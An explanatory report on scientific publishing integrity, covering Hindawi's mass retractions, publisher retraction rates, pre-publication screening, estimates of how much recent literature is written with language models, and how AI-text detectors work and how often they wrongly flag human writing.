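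Database companies acted faster than publishers retracted papers. In March 2023 Clarivate removed 19 Hindawi journals from Web of Science, an index that many universities use to decide which publications count. Those journals published half of Hindawi's articles in 2022, according to a George Washington University blog post. Hindawi closed four journals that May, and Wiley closed 19 more a year later.

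A Wiley spokesperson acknowledged that fraud had affected some of those 19 journals but attributed the closures to other factors, such as a lack of submissions, according to UKSG (2024), a British association for libraries and publishers. The effects of fraud and low submissions are hard to separate. CAMD's *Wiley close 19 journals from Hindawi takeover* reports that eleven of the 19 had lost their indexing in Web of Science, and authors who need an indexed publication have little reason to submit to a journal that isn't indexed.

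The three-month pause cost Wiley $9 million in revenue in one quarter, Retraction Watch reported. Wiley estimated the loss at $35–40 million for the financial year that began in May 2023. Its research division had earned $1.08 billion the year before, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley to restructure after challenging year*, so the estimated loss was between 3% and 4% of that. Wiley also gave up the Hindawi name.

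### How other publishers compare

Other publishers besides Hindawi retracted papers in bulk. In the same two months of 2022, IOP Publishing announced nearly 500 retractions of probable paper-mill articles, and PLOS announced more than 100 for manipulated reviewing. One Sage journal later passed 1,500 retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *A new journal record*.

*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) compared 46,087 retractions from 1997 to February 2026. The table shows total retractions and retractions per 10,000 publications. A reinstatement reverses a retraction.

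| Publisher | Retractions | Per 10,000 | Median days from publication to retraction | Expressions of concern | Reinstatements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320.0 | 480 | 22 | 0 |
| IOS Press | 1,671 | 283.8 | 651 | 1 | 0 |
| PLOS | 1,080 | 26.8 | 1,568 | 212 | 0 |
| IEEE | 10,094 | 17.7 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 9.1 | 643 | 726 | 2 |
| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 6.5 | 758 | 201 | 10 |
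| Wiley | 3,817 | 6.2 | 940 | 87 | 0 |
| ACM | 354 | 5.7 | 189 | 1 | 0 |
| Sage | 1,217 | 5.5 | 818 | 467 | 0 |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 4.0 | 558 | 575 | 86 |

Retraction rates depend partly on how much publishers investigate, and a publisher that never investigates will have a rate of zero. Hindawi's rate, the highest, is 80 times Elsevier's, the lowest, but Hindawi did not necessarily publish 80 times as much fraud. Before 2022, Hindawi's own record looked unremarkable, with about 26 retractions a year from 2009 to 2019.

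ACM, a society for computer scientists, describes the threshold for retraction in its policy as "extremely high". Of its 354 retractions, 348 were for compromised peer review, nearly all from two conference proceedings that it retracted in 2021. It has no retractions for plagiarism or misconduct, although both are common reasons elsewhere. Oppenlaender argues that this high standard of proof is the most likely explanation, because authors can contest findings of plagiarism or fabricated data more easily than large and obvious corruption of peer review. ACM also moves some papers to a private archive that outsiders cannot inspect, so its public record may be incomplete.

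IEEE looks like the fastest publisher by far, and Oppenlaender takes its record as proof that large-scale retraction need not be slow. But 9,526 of its retractions came with little or no explanation, so it is hard to tell what IEEE was catching so quickly. IEEE also left many papers containing tortured phrases unretracted.

Elsevier accounts for 86 of the 98 reinstatements, which Oppenlaender suggests may reflect a willingness to correct mistakes. The ten publishers together reinstated about one paper for every 470 they retracted. This is a lower limit on the rate of wrongful retractions, since most retracted papers are never reviewed again. Hindawi reinstated none, which could mean that its assessors were very accurate or that authors had no practical way to reopen a case.

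### From warning to retraction

The delays in the table run from publication, so they do not show how long a publisher took to act once somebody had raised a concern. Interviewees told the STM Association that a clear plagiarism case might take weeks and a disputed one months or years. Individual cases bear this out:

| Case | First known concern | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hindawi special issues | PubPeer comments in 2021; a chief editor in April 2022 | First of the 511 retractions in November 2022 |
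| A bone cancer paper in a Hindawi journal | PubPeer comment in April 2023; report to the publisher in mid-2023 | No notice 19 months after the report |
| *Bioengineered* (Taylor & Francis) | Spike in submissions and authorship changes in 2021 | "Under investigation" notices in 2025; 119 retractions in October 2026 |

Hindawi took about seven months from its chief editor's complaint, which is fairly quick for an investigation that covered 16 journals. *Bioengineered* took much longer. Its editors began investigating in 2021, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). Clarivate dropped the journal from Web of Science in May 2025, and in July the publisher suspended new submissions so staff could concentrate on the backlog. The publisher marked more than 1,000 articles as under investigation, so the 119 retractions in October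 2026 covered only a fraction of them.

Those notices at least warned readers, but Hindawi issued only 22 expressions of concern against 11,486 retractions, so most of its suspect papers went from no warning straight to retraction. Flintoft and colleagues recommended that publishers agree on when to mark papers during an investigation, and said Hindawi planned to put warnings on whole special issues. Some papers were missed altogether. Two years after the scandal broke, Heathers searched Hindawi's archive for "bosom" and found an unretracted paper on breast cancer that referred to a "bosom tumor". Wiley later moved the paper to its own website.

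Other researchers can cite a suspect paper throughout the delay. Studies that Oppenlaender reviews show that citations continue long after retraction and that retracted findings turn up in policy documents, so readers are unlikely to be more wary of a paper with no notice at all. But a paper's citation count can overstate how many people it has misled. In 2022 Cabanac noticed a paper, which the Problematic Paper Screener had flagged, with 107 citations and only 62 downloads in under two months, as Retraction Watch recounts in *How thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers and make for fake metrics*. Fraudulent citations raise someone's citation metrics without necessarily influencing any research, so they may do less damage than a single citation by a scientist who builds an experiment on a fake result.

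### Stopping papers before publication

Retraction is slow, public and expensive, so publishers have put more effort into screening manuscripts. Most research integrity teams began with two or three people, and some large publishers now employ more than 100. Springer Nature's research integrity director told Times Higher Education that its team has 55 people and has tripled in size in recent years.

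The STM Association describes checks at several stages. After the first software screen, staff watch for manipulated peer review, and some publishers check again just before acceptance, because a mill can change the authors or add citations while revising a paper that looked clean at first. One publisher noticed a surge of weak papers based on the same kind of public dataset, similar to the formulaic health-survey papers Spick described. It wrote a new policy and began rejecting papers that did not meet it, without sending them to reviewers.

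Another large publisher screened more than two million submissions with a new tool in eight or nine months. The STM Association's report does not include how many submissions the tool stopped or how often it was wrong. According to the report, false positives still need work, because too many create more cases than staff can handle.

The STM Integrity Hub, launched in 2022, does publish a count. In September 2025, more than 35 publishers were using the Hub, which was screening 125,000 papers a month and intercepting about 1,000 (STM, 2025). That is around 12,000 interceptions a year, slightly more than all of Hindawi's retractions. By June 2026, the Hub was screening 200,000 papers a month from more than 50 publishers but still intercepting about 1,000 (STM, 2026).

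Taken literally, these figures mean that the share of papers intercepted fell from 0.8% to 0.5%. The publishers that joined later may attract fewer mills, or the mills may have learned to avoid the checks. STM may also have updated the volume but not the number of interceptions, since the June leaflet still gives September 2025 as the date of its data.

Even an up-to-date count would not show how well the Hub works. Its recall depends on how many fakes it missed, which nobody has counted. The most it could be is:

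maximum recall = papers intercepted / (papers screened × base rate)

This assumes that every intercepted paper was fake. If some were genuine, the true recall is lower. The table applies the formula to both sets of figures, using base rates of 1%, 2% and 10%. The 2% rate is the lowest share of suspect submissions at any journal in the six-publisher analysis described earlier, and 10% is close to the estimates for published cancer papers.

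| Assumed base rate | Maximum recall, September 2025 | Maximum recall, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 50% |
| 2% | 40% | 25% |
| 10% | 8% | 5% |

The same 1,000 interceptions could therefore come from a system that catches most fakes or one that misses nearly all of them. They may also involve fewer than 1,000 different papers, because a mill can send a rejected manuscript to another journal. A Hindawi executive warned in 2022 that closing down a ring at one publisher "can simply move the problem to others".

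Publishers could estimate how many fakes the Hub misses by investigating a random sample of the papers it passes. If they examined 500 and found ten fakes, or 2%, then at the June volume the Hub would be missing roughly 4,000 fakes a month and catching about one in five. Publishers would have to investigate the sample fully, requesting raw data and checking the authors, because another automated screen might miss the same papers.

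Wrongful rejections are harder to count than wrongful retractions. A retraction leaves a public notice that the author can dispute and that researchers such as Oppenlaender can include in a comparison. A rejected author gets a private letter, which doesn't have to mention fraud. Journals reject most manuscripts anyway, about four in five at Elsevier, so an honest author may never learn that a screen wrongly flagged their paper.

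## How much of the literature is now written with language models?

Estimates of the share of 2025 biomedical papers that contain a language model's writing range from 12% to 77%. Researchers disagree less about the evidence than this range suggests, because they count different things and have to guess how scientists would be writing now if ChatGPT had never come out.

### Chatbot phrases left in print

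The crudest evidence is text that authors copied from a chatbot by accident. Some papers contain "as an AI language model", a stock disclaimer, or "regenerate response", the label of a button in ChatGPT. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions both kinds of phrase. Stanford HAI's *How Much Research Is Being Written by Large Language Models?* (2024) describes a paper in an Elsevier journal that went viral in March 2024 because its introduction opened with the chatbot's reply to its user.

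*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) puts the number of papers from early 2023 with a telltale chatbot phrase at a few dozen, compared with several million papers published each year. The real number of machine-written papers is far higher, because most chatbot answers don't contain such a phrase, and an author who reads the text once will delete any that appear.

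Even the minimum estimate needs checking. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* reports that the phrase "as of my last knowledge update" appeared once in the 2020 literature and 136 times in 2022. But ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it can't account for many papers from that year. The search also could not exclude papers that study language models and quote their output.

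### Measuring a population without judging any paper

A word that looks innocent in any one paper can still reveal how many papers a model has touched. Suppose that a word appears in 1% of abstracts written by people, 21% of abstracts written by a language model and 3% of this year's abstracts. The share β that the model wrote follows from the same correction as the base rate of paper-mill articles, with the machine rate in place of recall and the human rate in place of the false positive rate:

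β = (observed rate − human rate) / (machine rate − human rate) = (3 − 1) / (21 − 1) = 10%

Of 1,000 abstracts, the model wrote 100, and 21 of those contain the word. People wrote the other 900, and 9 of those contain it. An editor who rejected all 30 abstracts with the word would wrongly reject 9 written by people and miss 79 written by the model. The 10% estimate is still right because it is calculated from the word's overall rate, which doesn't require identifying who wrote each abstract. With 100,000 abstracts, chance would move the estimate by only about half a percentage point either way.

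The calculation assumes that each abstract comes entirely from a person or entirely from a model, and that we know both rates. The human rate is the rate we would see this year if nobody used language models, which we can no longer observe. The machine rate depends on which models scientists use, what they ask for and how much they edit the output. Small changes in either rate can change the result a great deal, as the table shows for an observed rate of 3%.

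| Situation | Human rate | Machine rate | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1% | 21% | 10% |
| People pick up the word themselves | 2% | 21% | 5% |
| People start to avoid the word | 0.5% | 21% | 12% |
| Authors delete it from half the model's abstracts | 1% | about 11% | 20% |

### Excess words in biomedical abstracts

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, avoided guessing the machine rate. They applied to words the idea of excess mortality, the number of deaths in a pandemic above what earlier years would predict. They used 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. For each of 26,657 words, they used the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of 2024 abstracts containing the word, then compared the prediction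 with the actual share. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted. The share containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted.

Scientists' vocabulary changes over time, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same test on earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its predicted share by more than one percentage point. The pandemic produced up to 190 excess words in a year, nearly all of them subject terms such as "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454 excess words, and 379 of them were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives that could appear in a paper on any topic.

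The gap between the observed rate and the human rate equals β × (machine rate − human rate). The difference in brackets can't be more than 1, so the gap is a lower bound on β, and often well below it. In the worked example, the gap is 2 percentage points, while the true share, β, is 10%.

To get a higher minimum estimate, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. With a list of 291 rare style words, the share of such abstracts was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected, and with a separate list of ten common ones, including "crucial" and "notably", it was 13.4 points higher. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, or about 200,000 papers a year.

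The lower bound on the share written with language models was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for those from China, South Korea and Taiwan. It was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined and 25% for the journal *Sensors*. Some of these differences may reflect editing. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may use models just as often but be better at noticing and removing unnatural words.

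Gray got a similar result from the full text of papers in all fields. He assumed that without ChatGPT, marker words would have kept spreading at their fastest earlier yearly rate, which makes his estimate cautious. Even so, the surplus of papers with at least two of eight words such as "pivotal" and "invaluable" equaled 12.2% of the year's output in 2024. As a control, he searched for papers containing "red", "blue" or "yellow" and found a surplus of 0.6%.

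Marker words also appear together far more than they used to. In *How Much Are LLMs Changing the Language of Academic Papers After ChatGPT?* (2025), Kousha and Thelwall examined over 2.4 million biomedical papers and found that the correlation between using "underscore" and using "pivotal" in a paper rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. A model that rewrites a whole text is likely to insert several such words at once, whereas if authors were each picking up a fashionable word or two, the words would probably be scattered across different papers.

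### Fitting a mixture of human and machine text

Liang and colleagues generated their own machine text to estimate how often language models use each word. They took paragraphs that scientists had published before ChatGPT, had a language model reduce each one to an outline, and then had it write a new paragraph from the outline. They used the original paragraphs to estimate each word's human rate and the new ones to estimate its machine rate.

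From these rates they could calculate P(X), the probability that a sentence written by a person would contain the particular set of words in sentence X, and Q(X), the same probability for a sentence written by the model. They then looked for the β that makes the sentences in real papers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood:

β = the value that maximises Σ log[(1 − β) × P(X) + β × Q(X)]

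For the earlier example of one word and 1,000 abstracts, the sum is 30 × log(0.01 + 0.2β) + 970 × log(0.99 − 0.2β). It is largest at β = 10%, the same answer as before. The full vocabulary gives a more stable estimate because every word adds some evidence.

The data came from 1,121,912 papers on arXiv, on its biology counterpart bioRxiv and in 15 *Nature* group journals. By September 2024, language models had substantially altered an estimated 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts. The figure was 7.7% in mathematics and 8.9% in the *Nature* group.

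Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and machine text in known proportions, and its estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. However, no mixture had more than 25% machine text. The method also tends to underestimate high shares and overestimate low ones. It estimated a share of 2.4% for computer science in November 2022, before ChatGPT was available, so a couple of the 22.5 points are probably false positives.

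The choice of machine text matters more. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, note that two teams using this general approach estimated 18% and 35% for computer science abstracts from early 2024. They attribute the difference to the models and prompts each team used to produce its machine text.

### From a floor to an estimate

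Holzwarth and colleagues went back to counting excess words and tried to turn the floor into an estimate. They started by assuming the highest possible machine rate, 100%, which gives:

β ≥ (observed rate − human rate) / (1 − human rate)

In December 2025, for example, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained "these", compared with the 33% predicted by the trend from 2018 to 2022. The formula turns this 17-point gap into a floor of 17/67, or 25%. The researchers then used a list of words so long that almost any text a model had worked on would contain at least one of them. The machine rate for such a list is close to 100%, so they treated the result as an estimate of β rather than a floor.

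The team applied this to 1.19 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of full biomedical articles. They estimated that 52% of papers from 2024 and 77% from 2025 showed signs of language model use, rising to 89% in December 2025. For abstracts from 2024, the figure was 31%, more than double the earlier minimum estimate of 13.5%. Wang (2026) reported in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* that Kobak, who worked on both studies, at first suspected a calculation error.

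A long list makes the estimate more sensitive to the human rate, because most papers already contained at least one listed word before ChatGPT. Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed list of 251 words to compare countries. In 2022, 83% of all papers had at least one of these words, and in 2025, 95% did. Their estimate of 68% from this list implies that about 84% of papers would have contained one without language models. If changes in people's own writing had raised that figure to 90%, the estimate would fall to 50%. The team tested the procedure on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points. But they gave the procedure the correct human rate, so the simulation could not test whether the trend line is right.

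Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, compared how often marker words occurred per 1,000 words in Elsevier, MDPI, Frontiers and PLOS articles before and after 2022, and measured how far the two distributions had moved apart. This gave estimates of 12% for 2023, 36% for 2024 and 57% for 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues consider these figures too low, because many papers written with a model's help still use the words at rates normal before 2022.

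Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, tested how much the estimated share of model-assisted papers depends on the rate at which humans use marker words. They counted 38 of these words in the full text of 207,111 papers. They took the human rate from papers from before 2020 and the machine rate from 392 papers whose authors disclosed using a model. Their central estimates for 2025 ranged from 54% to 80% under three assumptions about how the human rate continued after 2020. No variation they tried brought the estimate below 36%.

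In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, an editor at the *Open Journal of Astrophysics* who blogs as telescoper (2026) objected that language was changing long before AI, and wanted a comparison of 2006–2010 with 2011–2015 as a control. Kobak and colleagues ran a similar test on earlier years and found no change on the scale of 2024's, but they studied biomedicine rather than astronomy.

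### Polishing or writing

Some researchers have used detectors that judge individual passages instead of counting words across a whole literature. Richard She, a biologist in Singapore, ran one called Pangram on thousands of biomedical articles. It classified at least one passage as machine-written in 12.4% of the articles from 2025 (Nanyang Technological University, *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?*, 2026). *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) examined nearly all American doctoral dissertations in science and engineering since 2019. It found no AI writing before 2023, but found it in 29% of dissertations from 2026.

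| Study | Texts | Date | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% | Abstracts with a trace |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | 31% | Abstracts with a trace |
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts | September 2024 | 22.5% | Substantially altered sentences |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | 2025 | 77% | Papers with a trace anywhere |
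| Siler | Full papers from four publishers | 2025 | 57% | Papers with a trace anywhere |
| Saad and Ting | Full astronomy papers | 2025 | 54–80% | Papers with a trace anywhere |
| Nanyang Technological University | Biomedical papers | 2025 | 12.4% | Papers with a machine-written passage |
| Gross and colleagues | American dissertations | 2026 | 29% | Dissertations with AI writing |

Estimates are higher for longer texts because a paper counts if a model was used on any part of it. Holzwarth and colleagues took random 255-word passages from papers published in December 2025 and estimated that a model had been used on 68% of passages from discussion sections and 32% from methods sections. Estimates can also differ widely between neighbouring specialities. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates 34.6% for abstracts in construction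 journals in 2025 and 12.9% for those in geotechnical journals.

The kind of help authors get from models probably explains much of the gap between 12.4% and 77%. An author can have a model fix the grammar, translate a draft, rewrite every paragraph or write the whole paper from notes, and any of these may leave marker words. Gray told Wang that current tools can't distinguish a fully generated text from one a model only polished. Liang and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem. Their estimate rose by only about one percentage point when they had a model proofread existing abstracts, so it mostly reflects heavier rewriting.

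Surveys suggest that light use is more common. In a spring 2024 survey of 5,229 researchers, cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, 28% had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. In a mid-2025 survey, more than 70% of respondents used it for writing assistance. That is close to the estimate of 77%, although people who answer surveys about AI may be keener on it than their colleagues.

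Disclosures are too rare to settle the question. Only 0.81% of astronomy papers from 2025 disclosed the use of a language model, about one for every 66 papers with a trace of model use. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations did. Almost all the astronomers who disclosed using a model said it was for grammar, clarity or language editing, but in telescoper's experience, such authors understate how much they used it.

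### The fall of "delve"

Authors who read the lists of marker words can avoid using them. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words month by month in 1.29 million arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2024. In March and April 2024, widely read studies drew attention to words that ChatGPT overused, including "intricate", "realm" and "showcasing". The frequency of these words and "delve" had been rising steeply but began to fall in April. "Significant" and "additionally" kept becoming more frequent. A less widely cited paper had named them too, but they are so common that few readers would suspect anyone for using them. "Is" and "are", which ChatGPT uses less than people do, kept declining.

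Geng and Trotta think authors kept using ChatGPT but removed the words that had become embarrassing. Removing them takes very little effort. When the researchers told a model to avoid four of the words, it used them much less, though it did not drop them entirely.

Another team attributed the fall to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the fall began too early for that, in April. GPT-4o could still have contributed to the later decline. Other signs of AI writing have changed since. Pew Research Center sampled 490,000 web pages and found that typical AI vocabulary was about as common at the start of 2026 as two years earlier, while em dashes had more than doubled, perhaps because newer models write differently.

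People also pick up words from one another and from chatbots, so some of the excess in papers could come from authors who never used a model. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites a study of podcasts and academic talks in which "delve" rose abruptly in spontaneous speech after ChatGPT's release. Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be much smaller and slower than direct use, but they did not measure it. Differences between countries support their view. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates for 2025 were 85% for South Korea and 28% for the United Kingdom, and if authors were only picking up words from others, British authors should have done so too.

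Other people now avoid words they would once have used. A reader commented under Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts* (2025), "I like the word 'delve' but dare not use it these days". This pushes people's own use of these words below its old trend, so researchers who rely on the trend will underestimate how many papers were written with a model's help. Nobody knows whether this effect outweighs that of people adopting the words.

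Saad and Ting found that the excess of marker words in assisted papers more than halved between 2023 and 2026. In the worked example, if the machine rate fell from 21% to 11%, a researcher still using the old rate would report a share of 10% when the true share was 20%. Saad and Ting re-measured the excess every quarter in papers that disclosed AI use, so they could tell whether marker words were declining because fewer papers were assisted or because assisted papers contained fewer of them. This works only if authors who disclose AI use write much like those who use it without disclosing it. Other researchers have begun to study sentence patterns, which are harder to remove than single words. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) tracks the spread of antithesis, the pairing of opposites in a sentence, through papers on language technology.

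### What a trace of AI says about fraud

Marker words seem only weakly connected with bad papers. Gray notes that Kousha and Thelwall found more of these words in papers that journals later retracted. Geng and Trotta found "intricate" and some other words more often in papers withdrawn from arXiv, but the difference was not very large.

SCIgen text was nearly conclusive evidence of a fake because honest authors had no use for SCIgen, but honest authors do use language models. Suppose that 77% of papers contain a trace of a language model, that 2% of papers are fake and that every fake contains a trace. A perfect detector of such traces would flag all the fakes, but they would make up only 2.6% of the papers it flagged. If 10% of papers were fake, that share would still be only 13%.

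## Can a detector tell whether one particular paper was machine-written?

Word counts across a whole literature cannot identify which papers a model wrote, so an editor judging one manuscript needs a different tool. The best commercial detectors recognise most text that a language model wrote from scratch, and they rarely flag text that people wrote before ChatGPT. They are much less reliable when a person and a model both worked on the text, when the model is new, or when someone has put it through rewriting software. The editor cannot tell from the score alone which of these situations applies.

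### Scoring how predictable a text is

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. To measure how predictable a passage is, a program runs it through a model, records the probability of each word that actually appears, and averages the logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log P(word, given the words before it)

N is the number of words. If the words in a three-word passage have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its base-2 log-perplexity is (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2. Language models tend to choose probable words, so their text usually scores lower than a person's. The simplest detectors flag any text that scores below a fixed value.

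*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares a passage with slightly altered versions of itself. Almost any change to a model's own wording makes it less probable, because that wording is already close to the most probable version, while changes to a person's wording can raise or lower its probability. The program hides random pairs of words, about 15% of the text in all, and has a second model fill the gaps. It does this up to 100 times, then subtracts the average log-probability of the altered versions from that of the original. It divides the difference by the standard deviation of the altered versions' log-probabilities and flags the passage if the result is above a threshold.

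Mitchell and colleagues measured success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. DetectGPT reached 0.95 on fake news articles written by GPT-NeoX, a 2022 model, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most machine text at the strict threshold an editor needs.

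DetectGPT works best if the tester can look up probabilities from the same model that wrote the text, which ChatGPT did not allow. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to detect machine text without those probabilities, and to solve what the paper calls the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will contain unlikely words, and a detector without access to the request will classify it as human writing.

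Binoculars uses two closely related language models. It calculates the text's perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under one model, then divides this by the cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely the other model's predictions are under the first at the same points in the text. An odd topic raises both numbers, so the ratio stays about the same. Scores below 0.901 indicate machine-written text. GPT-4's paragraph about the capybara scored 0.73, although its perplexity was above the average for human text. The method assumes that the model that wrote the text resembles the two scoring models more than a person does. In 2024 that assumption held well enough for Binoculars to catch more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

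### Training on pairs of human and machine text

The other main design learns from examples of human and machine text. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company, Pangram Labs, built its detector from a pool of about 28 million human documents written in 2021 or earlier. For some of these documents, a language model writes a "mirror", a new text of the same kind on the same subject. A neural network then learns to tell originals from mirrors. Because each pair shares a topic, the network has to rely on how the text is written.

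Most pairs are easy, and adding more random ones soon stops helping. The company therefore runs the partly trained network on a large pool of human documents, collects the ones the network wrongly flags as machine-written, creates mirrors for them and trains the network again. This focuses the training on the human writing that looks most like a machine's.

The detector Pangram splits a long paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, according to NeurIPS (2026), a machine learning conference that has used it. It flags a window if it estimates the probability of AI text to be above 0.75, and the paper's score is the share of flagged windows. A paper can therefore score 100% even if people wrote some of its sentences.

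A trained classifier doesn't need probabilities from the model that wrote the text, but it relies on future machine text resembling the examples it learned from. Emi and Spero predicted in 2024 that Pangram would be the only detector to keep its accuracy as models improved. Tests in 2026 found that its accuracy held up for some models but not others.

### How often detectors flag human writing

Early commercial detectors did badly. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested a range of them in 2023 and concluded that they were unsuitable as evidence of misconduct. *Détection d'articles scientifiques générés automatiquement* (Labbé, 2024) compares that conclusion with one vendor's claim of 98.5% reliability.

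Later tests are far more favourable. They use text written before ChatGPT, almost certainly by people. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) ran Pangram on manuscripts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used abstracts from the journal *PNAS*. Two other papers also tested GPTZero, a rival product. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts from four fields, and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) used conference reviews.

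| Test | Detector | Human texts | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evanko and Di Natale | Pangram | 18,467 abstracts, 2021–2022 | 0.22% |
| Evanko and Di Natale | Pangram | 18,303 methods sections, 2021–2022 | 0.07% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram | 5,000 abstracts, 2009–2018 | 0.02% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram and GPTZero | 306 abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% |
| Saha and colleagues | Pangram | Conference reviews, 2013–2017 | 0% |
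| Saha and colleagues | GPTZero | Conference reviews, 2013–2017 | 1% |

Some of these results may overstate the detectors' accuracy, because old abstracts and reviews are freely available online and the companies may have trained their detectors on them. The AACR's manuscripts are probably a better test, because the submitted versions were not public. Pangram's rate was highest on those manuscripts.

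Even at that rate, most flags would be correct, because machine-written prose is common, unlike SCIgen papers, which were so rare that false flags could easily outnumber them. If models wrote 20% of abstracts, and a detector caught only half of those and had a false positive rate of 0.22%, about 98% of its flags would be correct.

The rates may not hold for what people write now. People may have picked up words from chatbots, and recent human writing is hard to collect without some machine text mixed in. Pangram flagged 14.9% of Karr and colleagues' abstracts from 2023–2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, but some of those authors had surely used a model. Pangram's rate was 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Karr and colleagues found that texts with many long or academic words tended to get higher scores, which could put some fields at a disadvantage. But neither detector flagged any of the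 74 theology abstracts from 2013–2015, so theologians' style probably doesn't fully explain the field's high rate.

Free detectors vary much more. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), Park, Jeong and Kim ran 13 of them on pre-ChatGPT manuscripts by non-native English speakers. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts. The faster version of DetectGPT introduced in *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) flagged 25.2%. A classifier of the type OpenAI released for GPT-2 flagged 93.1%, and one simple predictability score flagged every manuscript. Binoculars' low rate comes with many misses, though. In Saha and colleagues' test, it caught only about 22% of reviews written entirely by a varied and mostly newer set of models.

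### Authors writing in a second language

In 2023 researchers found that seven widely used detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native speakers taking the TOEFL, an English test, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) traces the errors to predictable wording, since the essays that every detector flagged had unusually low perplexity, meaning that a language model could predict their words more easily. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to improve the essays' word choice, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

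That finding is still widely cited, but it does not describe the best current detectors. Emi and Spero report that their own detector, Pangram, flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates. They also report that GPTZero flagged 7.7% of the TOEFL essays after an update in 2023. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, says it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The 2023 pattern may not apply in other languages either. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech are less predictable than those by native speakers.

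The free detectors that Park and colleagues tested were still affected by style. The researchers compared results for 135,389 manuscripts before and after a professional editor had corrected the English. In the pre-ChatGPT manuscripts, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered the rate for MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. The study did not include Pangram or GPTZero.

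Non-native speakers may still be flagged more often because they have more reason to ask a model for help with their English. Evanko and Di Natale found that authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to submit AI-generated text. Even a detector that never made a mistake would therefore flag non-native speakers more often, and a journal that punished every flag would affect them most.

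### Models released after the detector

When a current model writes a text from scratch, commercial detectors usually catch it. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 texts by recent models, including research abstracts. Pangram caught 98.3% of Saha and colleagues' fully machine-written reviews, and GPTZero caught 95.8%.

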